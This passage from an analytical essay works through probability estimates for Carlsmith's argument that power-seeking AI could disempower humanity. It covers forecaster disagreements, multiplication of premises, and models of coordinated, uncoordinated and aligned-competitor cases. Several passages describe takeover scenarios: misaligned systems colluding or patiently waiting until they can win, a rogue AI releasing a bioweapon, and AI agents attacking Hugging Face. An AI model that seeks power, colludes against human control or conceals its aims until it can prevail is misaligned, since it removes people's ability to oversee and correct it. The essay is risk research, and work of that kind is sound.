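| 3. Alignment is difficult | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. A trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Total the forecasters gave | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' 2023 figures imply a 42% chance that the first three premises are all true, about twice Carlsmith's estimate. They were much more optimistic than he was about what happens after deployment. Their probability for the disempowerment step is an eighth of his, and their probabilities for premises 4 and 6 are each about two fifths of his.

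It is unclear why their median for the step fell so far between the two rounds. Discussion may have persuaded some of them, but the group had also changed. Carlsmith's summary gives no breakdown of how far they expected AI systems to compete or cooperate.

The 2023 medians multiply to 0.2%, but the median of the totals was 1%. These figures can differ without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three forecasters judge an argument with two premises. One gives the premises 10% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 10%, and the third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, and these medians multiply to 1%. But the forecasters' totals are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median total is 10%.

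In the first round, one AI expert gave six probabilities that multiply to about 0.4%, but put the total at 15%. The expert may have been thinking of other kinds of AI catastrophe, or may not have trusted the multiplication. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland worried that breaking the argument down this way pushes everyone's estimates too low.

The 2070 deadline could also lower the probabilities given for slow, uncoordinated disempowerment. In the earlier example of AI systems whose assets outgrew people's, the human share of assets took about 29 years to fall below 1%. If that process began in 2050, it would finish around 2079, so a forecaster who was certain it would happen should still say the step will not come true by 2070.

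The superforecasters gave a higher figure over a longer period. They put a 40% chance on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, by 2070. If it arrived by then, they saw a 6% chance that loss of control over it would cause extinction or drastically reduce humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, more than twice their total for Carlsmith's argument by 2070. The questions also differ in other ways, so the extra time may explain only part of the gap.

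### Why didn't Carlsmith move closer to them?

Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk only a little after the superforecasters reported. He had read some of their written arguments, and they didn't change his mind. He was also unsure how far to trust forecasts given without arguments on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He already knew that many thoughtful people considered AI less dangerous than he did, so he had taken some of this disagreement into account.

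He admitted that he couldn't ignore them completely. If higher figures would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried. Suppose, for illustration, that his estimate was 10% and he thought there was an 80% chance that the superforecasters would come in lower than him. If a higher figure from them would have raised his estimate to 14%, a lower one should reduce it to 9%, because

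0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%.

The adjustment is small because he had expected the result. It would have to be larger if he had been surprised.

His first reason is probably weaker than it looks. He acknowledges that much of the disagreement is over how much weight to give each consideration. Those weights are hard to argue about in writing, and judging them may be where good forecasters have the greatest advantage. A superforecaster with no new argument about recalls, bans and shutdowns might still judge better than he does how often they work. He has a better case for not deferring on premise 6, which is largely a question of ethics.

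The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a separate study in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagree about AI risk. It compared a sceptical group, made up mostly of superforecasters, with a more concerned group. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the two groups were largely uncertain about different things. The concerned group most wanted to know how alignment research would turn out. The sceptics cared more about whether new lethal technologies would appear and whether AI systems would demonstrate harmful power-seeking. Answering one group's questions would therefore often have done little to persuade the other. The groups also disagreed less about the long term than about the near future.

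All these forecasts are several years old. In May 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2043 at only 12%, which probably looks low to most readers now. The forecasters also hadn't seen the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, which is arguably the kind of demonstration the sceptics had in mind. The attack gives them a reason to raise their probability for premise 4. Its effect on the disempowerment step is less clear, because the attack ended within days but was not fully corrected.

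### How much does the step matter to the total?

Carlsmith's other five credences multiply to about 12.8%, so his total is

0.128 × d,

where d is the probability of the disempowerment step. Each extra 10 percentage points on the step adds about 1.3 points to the total. Even if the step were certain, the total would be only 12.8%.

The probability given to this step changes the overall estimate much more for people who are confident in the other premises. The table combines three sets of credences in those premises with four values for this step: the superforecasters' 5%, Aschenbrenner's 20%, Carlsmith's 40% and Kokotajlo's 95%.

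| Disempowerment step | Total with Carlsmith's other credences | Total with Garfinkel's | Total with Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.07% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 9.2% |
| 40% | 5.1% | 0.5% | 18% |
| 95% | 12.2% | 1.3% | 44% |

Even with Kokotajlo's 95% for this step, Garfinkel's overall probability would be only 1.3%, largely because he gave premise 3 a probability of 15%. He named that premise as his most important disagreement with Carlsmith. If Kokotajlo used the superforecasters' 5% for this step, the product of his probabilities would fall from 44% to 2.3%. He actually gave an overall probability of 65%, and he too had doubts about multiplying so many premises.

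The table changes one premise at a time, but evidence about this step would often affect the others. If people turned out to be good at shutting down rogue systems early, they would also prevent much of the damage in premise 4. Halving Carlsmith's figure for the disempowerment step alone lowers his total to about 2.6%, and halving his figure for premise 4 as well lowers it to 1.3%.

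## How much does the estimate change when the cases are separated?

If Carlsmith's other credences are held fixed, his total can be anywhere from 0 to 12.8%, depending on the probability assigned to the disempowerment step. That probability depends on how the misaligned systems treat each other and whether people have capable AI systems on their side. None of the reviewers or superforecasters gave separate figures for these possibilities, so the numbers below are invented, but they can still show which disagreements affect the total most.

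### Three cases and six numbers

Suppose that Carlsmith's first four premises are true. The world could then be in one of three cases:

- In the coordinated case, misaligned systems collaborate against human control.
- In the uncoordinated case, misaligned systems seek power separately, often against one another.
- In the aligned-competitor case, misaligned systems face capable AI systems that serve human aims.

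A single world could have features of more than one case, so we need a rule to keep the cases from overlapping. One option is to assign a world to the aligned-competitor case whenever its aligned systems are roughly as strong as its misaligned ones, and to divide the remaining worlds by whether the misaligned systems collaborate. Under this rule, a system that takes over without help from other agents usually belongs in the uncoordinated case.

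The probability of disempowerment is a weighted sum,

d = w_C × p_C + w_U × p_U + w_A × p_A,

where each w is the chance that the world is in that case, each p is the chance that people lose their power if it is, and C, U and A stand for coordinated, uncoordinated and aligned-competitor. The weights must add up to 1. With illustrative weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and chances of disempowerment of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1,

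d = (0.3 × 0.7) + (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.38.

Multiplying by 0.128 gives a total risk of 4.9%. This is close to Carlsmith's 5%, but many other sets of numbers would give the same answer.

Now suppose that misaligned systems never collaborate. If all the weight on the coordinated case moves to the uncoordinated case, d falls to (0.8 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.26, and the total falls to 3.3%, about two thirds of the original risk. If the chance of disempowerment in the uncoordinated case is also 0.1 instead of 0.3, d is 0.10 and the total is 1.3%.

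If the systems don't collaborate because more of them are aligned, the weight should move to the aligned-competitor case instead, which makes d 0.20 and the total 2.6%.

The table varies only the chance of disempowerment in the uncoordinated case.

| Chance of disempowerment in the uncoordinated case | Total risk if collaboration is possible | Total risk if it never happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6% | 1.3% |
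| 30% | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6.2% | 5.4% |
| 70% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

This chance affects the total directly, and it also determines how much collaboration matters. Ruling out collaboration lowers d by

w_C × (p_C − p_U),

so the effect depends on how much more dangerous a coalition is than a crowd of rivals. In the bottom row of the table, rivals are as dangerous as a coalition, and it makes no difference whether AI systems can conspire. In the top row, ruling out collaboration removes nearly two thirds of the risk.

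Much of the dispute between Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith can be stated as a disagreement about p_U. Aschenbrenner argues that competition keeps dangerous agents in check, which would make p_U low. Carlsmith's example of the rival click-maximisers shows that p_U need not be low, but it doesn't show whether p_U should be 10% or 70%. That depends on the factors identified earlier for the uncoordinated case, such as whether misaligned systems keep what they gain and whether people can reverse their losses.

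The 30% could be split further by whether one system pulls far ahead of its rivals. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this happens, and that people lose their power 70% of the time if it does and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Then p_U is (0.2 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.30. Someone who thinks no system can pull far ahead, but agrees with the other numbers, would put p_U at 20%.

### Ten systems and one shared fault

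The uncoordinated case can be dangerous only if enough systems are misaligned at once. How likely this is depends heavily on whether their faults have a common cause.

Imagine ten equally powerful AI systems from ten developers, each with a 30% chance of being misaligned. They never communicate. There are three ways their chances might be related:

- The systems are independent, so one developer's failure gives no information about the others.
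- The systems share a single cause, so either all ten are misaligned or none is.
- The systems share a cause that doesn't completely settle the matter. There is a 30% chance that nobody has solved alignment, in which case each system has a 90% chance of being misaligned. Otherwise each has a 4.3% chance.

The last model keeps each system's overall chance of being misaligned at 30%, since (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.043) is about 0.30. In every model, then, three of the ten systems are misaligned on average.

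| Misaligned systems needed for disempowerment | Independent | Partly shared cause | Fully shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 55% | 30% |
| At least 4 | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| At least 7 | 1.1% | 30% | 30% |

If disempowerment takes seven misaligned systems, a shared cause of misalignment makes it almost thirty times as likely, even though the systems don't cooperate. If one is enough, a shared cause makes disempowerment much less likely, because ten independent developers have ten separate chances to produce a misaligned system.

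One misaligned system would be enough if it could take over without help, and the main worry would then be a large number of careless developers. If people could contain a few rogue systems at a time but not most of the world's AI, the number needed might be closer to seven, and the worry would be an unsolved alignment problem.

The partly shared model gives nearly the same estimate as the fully shared one when the threshold is high. If nobody has solved alignment, there is a 98.7% chance that at least seven of the ten systems are misaligned. If somebody has solved it and the others have adopted the solution, that outcome is very unlikely. Someone judging the disempowerment step therefore learns little from estimating each system's failure rate, and much more from asking whether the developers have an alignment method that works.

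The evidence that different companies' models make similar mistakes counts against full independence, and so does the structure of Carlsmith's argument. Anyone judging the disempowerment step has already assumed premise 3, that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. Given that assumption, the chance that alignment is unsolved should probably be higher than 30%. If it is 60% and the other numbers in the partly shared model stay the same, the chance of at least seven misaligned systems rises to 59%.

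Counting misaligned systems leaves out several important things, including that a misaligned system might never find it worthwhile to seek power. Suppose there is a 30% chance that all ten systems share a fault, and that if they do, each independently has a 50% chance of trying to seek power. The chance that at least seven try is then only 0.3 × 0.17, or about 5%. The risk reaches 30% only if the shared fault also leads most of the systems to act, and to act close enough together that people can't deal with them one by one.

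It also isn't always clear what counts as a separate system. Suppose the ten systems are two models, each sold under five names, and each model independently has a 30% chance of being misaligned. At least seven of the ten products would be misaligned only if both models were, and the chance of that is 0.3², or 9%, compared with 1.1% for ten independent systems. The systems also won't be equally strong, and one that runs most of the world's data centres could matter more than the other nine together.

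The threshold can also change over time. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden AI takeover with a gradual build-up of harm that weakens economic and political institutions until some event causes an irreversible collapse. If people can cope with six misaligned systems today but only three after a decade of such damage, the chance of disempowerment in the independent model rises from 1.1% to 35%, even though no system has become more likely to be misaligned.

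### Has every developer stopped?

Lifland thinks the six premises lead readers to ask the wrong question, which is whether a particular AI system, or set of systems, would disempower humanity. People are safe only once no developer anywhere will deploy a system that could do this. Lifland suspects that readers who have one system in mind find it hard to allow for all the other developers.

He compares the problem to a strategy board game, where players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. For AI, that position might be an agreement between the main developers to slow down, while alignment research continues and safer AI systems without the full set of APS abilities watch for dangerous ones.

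The difference could be large, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 20 developers, and each has a 99% chance of avoiding a dangerous release in any given year. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 20 avoid a dangerous release for 20 years is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 2%. Anyone who pictures only one developer in one year will feel quite safe, because the chance of avoiding a dangerous release is then 99%.

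Whether a dangerous release leads to disempowerment also depends on correction, and the same mistake is possible when estimating that step. Suppose people have a 90% chance of defeating each wave of rogue systems, and three waves come before 2070. The chance that people defeat all three is 0.9³, or 73%, which leaves a 27% chance that they lose their power. A reader who imagined only one wave would estimate 10%.

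This assumes that people learn nothing from each wave. If recalls, new laws and better defences halved the risk after each wave, from 10% to 5% and then 2.5%, the chance of people losing their power over the three waves would be about 17%.

Carlsmith replied that the probability of reaching a nearly ideal future was too broad a question for his report, because he would have had to consider people misusing aligned AI, mediocre futures, and existential risks unrelated to AI. But he agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and said that his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland accepted that the wider question would make the project harder, but still thought it important to work out which states would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

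Lifland's narrower question seems the right one for the uncoordinated case, where no single win or loss decides the outcome. Carlsmith does include the main idea in his report, where he writes that one decision to deploy a system may add little risk, but that small risks accumulate over time and across many actors. Misbehaviour by uncoordinated systems can then add up to a catastrophe that no single deployment caused. The disagreement is mostly about whether readers remember this when they choose an estimate.

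### Does multiplying premises make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute where Soares works, has warned about what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists several stages that must happen before an event, gives each a moderate probability, multiplies the probabilities, and concludes that the event is very unlikely.

His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which makes the overall chance 0.5⁶, or about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote about it, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 74%.

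Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably pictured the later stages as they looked in 2015, when he should have pictured a world in which Trump had already won four times. Those wins would have suggested that something was wrong with Silver's view of Trump. People can also get too low an answer by overlooking other routes to the same outcome, or by avoiding very high probabilities, as Carlsmith acknowledged.

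Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that if people try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n premises, their answer will drift towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for Carlsmith's six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. He suspected himself of the same error. He had got 77% from three premises, but got 69% when he quickly put numbers on all six, including 95% for the disempowerment step.

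As a commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* points out, the multiplication is correct. The error comes from the choice of probabilities. Some good forecasters also find the method useful. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one of them says that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. For example, they may hear about a border clash and think a war is likely, but going through the steps between the two usually lowers their estimate.

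Carlsmith told Soares that some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as someone being struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Multiplying the probabilities is right in that case. He thinks the skill is to divide an argument into about as many parts as it really has, and to make any common cause a premise of its own.

To reduce the problem, Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, which again gave about 5%. The last of the three, which he put at 20%, covers the same steps as premises 4 to 6 of the longer version, which multiply to about 25%. If the extra premises were pushing down his estimate of what happens after deployment, merging them should have raised it, but it didn't. The comparison isn't exact, because the shorter version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems.

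Carlsmith says that he tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the different versions, so their agreement is a weaker check than it looks. A better test would be to ask people who had never seen the six premises to judge the three-premise version. According to *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Good Judgment instead asked the superforecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a different answer from estimating the total directly.

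Carlsmith also wrote the argument in positive terms, so that each premise described a way for people to be fine. Soares objects that this doesn't fix the main problem, because any one of the premises is then enough to save humanity. If six such premises each have a 50% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is 63 in 64. He thinks survival instead requires many things to go right. In his example, people need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and handles it competently. Someone might give these chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival. He stresses that these are not his own estimates.

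Carlsmith found the example helpful, but doubted that people need all three conditions to survive. For instance, they might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. This could change the answer a lot. If people always survive when all three hold, and survive half the time when at least one fails, their chance is 0.225 + (0.775 × 0.5), or about 61%.

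An argument like Soares's can also contain the multiple-stage fallacy in the opposite direction. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a fictional dialogue, considers the claim that two dozen things will change when AI becomes too powerful to correct, and that developers must handle all of them. If each independently has a 95% chance of going well, the chance that all do is 29%. But they may not be independent, because a developer who understood the general problem might handle nearly all of them, just as an image generator that learns to draw hands well has probably learned a lot about drawing birds.

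Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, treat survival more like Carlsmith's positive version. They describe four layers of protection, any one of which would be enough if it worked. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the necessary research. If people build such systems anyway, the systems' goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each layer had a 50% chance of failing given that the earlier ones had failed, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. Cappelen and colleagues don't find this very reassuring, because they think an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the layers to rule out a significant risk.

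Their model and Soares's are easier to reconcile when there are many developers. Any one layer may be enough, but making it work can require many things to go right. A ban, as Cappelen and colleagues note, needs worldwide agreement. Safe goals, as Lifland points out, protect people only if nearly all of the strongest systems have them or the safe systems can restrain the others. The layers are therefore less reliable with many rival developers than they look with one careful developer.

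The weighted sum has a different weakness, because averaging moderate probabilities gives a moderate answer instead of the low one that multiplying them would give. Someone who is unsure and gives each of the three cases a 50% chance of disempowerment will get 50% for the step, whatever weights they use. The weighted sum does avoid the mistake, described in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, of listing many routes to an outcome, slightly overestimating each one, and adding them up. Six routes at 15% each would come to 90%. The weights prevent this, because giving one case more weight means giving another less.

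### How wide is the range?

Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% doesn't require extreme probabilities for the premises. If each of the six premises had a probability of 46%, the total would be about 1% (0.46⁶), and at 86% each it would be about 40%. His own six credences are equivalent to about 61% each. Small changes in confidence can therefore change the total a lot if they affect every premise. He says his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he quoted a range that went down to 0.1%.

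Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that this kind of uncertainty should make people expect a low risk, because one low probability is enough to make the whole product low. Suppose someone is unsure about two unrelated premises, and thinks each one's true probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%, so three of the four are below 10%. But their average is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%, and that average is the probability this person should give to both premises coming true.

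The average changes if the two uncertainties have a shared cause. If both premises are 90% likely when institutions are incompetent and 10% likely when they are not, the product is either 81% or 1%, and the average rises to 41%. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith named general incompetence in civilisation's response and a fast or concentrated rise in AI capabilities as possible common causes. He was less convinced that the difficulty of alignment had much to do with how soon advanced AI would arrive or how well people would respond.

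### Updating the early premises

Carlsmith's first two premises are the easiest to update, because they concern whether APS systems are possible and whether people have strong incentives to build them. A reader in 2026 who has seen companies compete to sell AI agents, and some of those agents attack Hugging Face, might treat both as nearly certain. With the first two credences set to 1 and the others unchanged, his total becomes

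0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 9.9%.

That is almost double his 2021 figure, although his view of alignment and disempowerment has not changed. The differences between the three cases also matter more.

| Assumption about the disempowerment step | d | Total with Carlsmith's 2021 credences | Total with premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three cases, with the original weights | 0.38 | 4.9% | 9.4% |
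| No collaboration | 0.26 | 3.3% | 6.4% |
| No collaboration, and 10% in the uncoordinated case | 0.10 | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Yudkowsky warns against leaving the probabilities of the later premises unchanged, though. How the early premises came true is evidence about the later ones. When Carlsmith gave premise 3 a 40% chance, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on alignment. If APS systems arrive in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time. Soares likewise said he would be far more hopeful if artificial general intelligence came after 2070.

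If an early arrival raises the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 60%, the total rises from 9.9% to 14.8%. But a gradual arrival, with several companies selling similar systems, might also give people more experience of failures and make a single runaway system less likely. If that lowers the probability of the disempowerment step from 40% to 26%, the total falls to 9.6%, close to the original 9.9%.

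### What would a trillion dollars of damage tell us?

Premise 4 should also change the weights of the three cases, because if AI systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, it is less likely that strong aligned systems were guarding against it.

Suppose the first three premises are true, and the coordinated, uncoordinated and aligned-competitor cases have probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%.

| Case | Chance before the damage | Chance of the damage in this case | Both | Chance given the damage |
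|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 20% | 90% | 18% | 30% |
| Uncoordinated | 40% | 75% | 30% | 50% |
| Aligned-competitor | 40% | 30% | 12% | 20% |

The damage happens in 60% of these futures, so dividing each figure in the "both" column by 0.6 gives the last column, which contains the weights used at the start. Someone who mistakenly kept the weights from before the damage was taken into account would get 30% for the disempowerment step instead of 38%. This is the first error Yudkowsky describes, judging a later stage as if the earlier one had given no information.

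Carlsmith seems to have had a similar worry about his own estimate. He told Soares he had been thinking of revising premise 5 to reflect a closer connection between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where people lose all their power.

Premise 4 doesn't require the damage to come before the takeover. A sudden, successful takeover could easily cause a trillion dollars of damage, making both premises true at once. If Soares is right that few AI systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone, most futures that satisfy premise 4 will satisfy premise 5 almost immediately.

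This affects what people should conclude if they see such damage and are still in charge. Suppose that of 100 futures with the damage, 30 have coordinated systems, 50 have uncoordinated ones and 20 have aligned competitors. With the original chances, people lose their power in 21, 15 and 2 of these futures respectively, or 38 in total. If the takeover is itself the first serious damage in 15 of the coordinated futures, because the systems waited until they could win, then people who have seen the damage and still have their power can rule those 15 out. They later lose it in 23 of the remaining 85 futures, or 27%.

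A survivable disaster would therefore be evidence that AI systems are dangerous, but also evidence against a patient conspiracy. It might also change how people behave. Carlsmith described to Soares a rogue AI that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stop it by turning off the internet and destroying many computers. Carlsmith could readily imagine research bans and threats to bomb large computing centres afterwards. Soares thought this disaster might change people's minds, but he didn't expect it to happen. He expected people to waste any lesser warning. His example was Covid, which he called a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics but didn't expect to end gain-of-function research.
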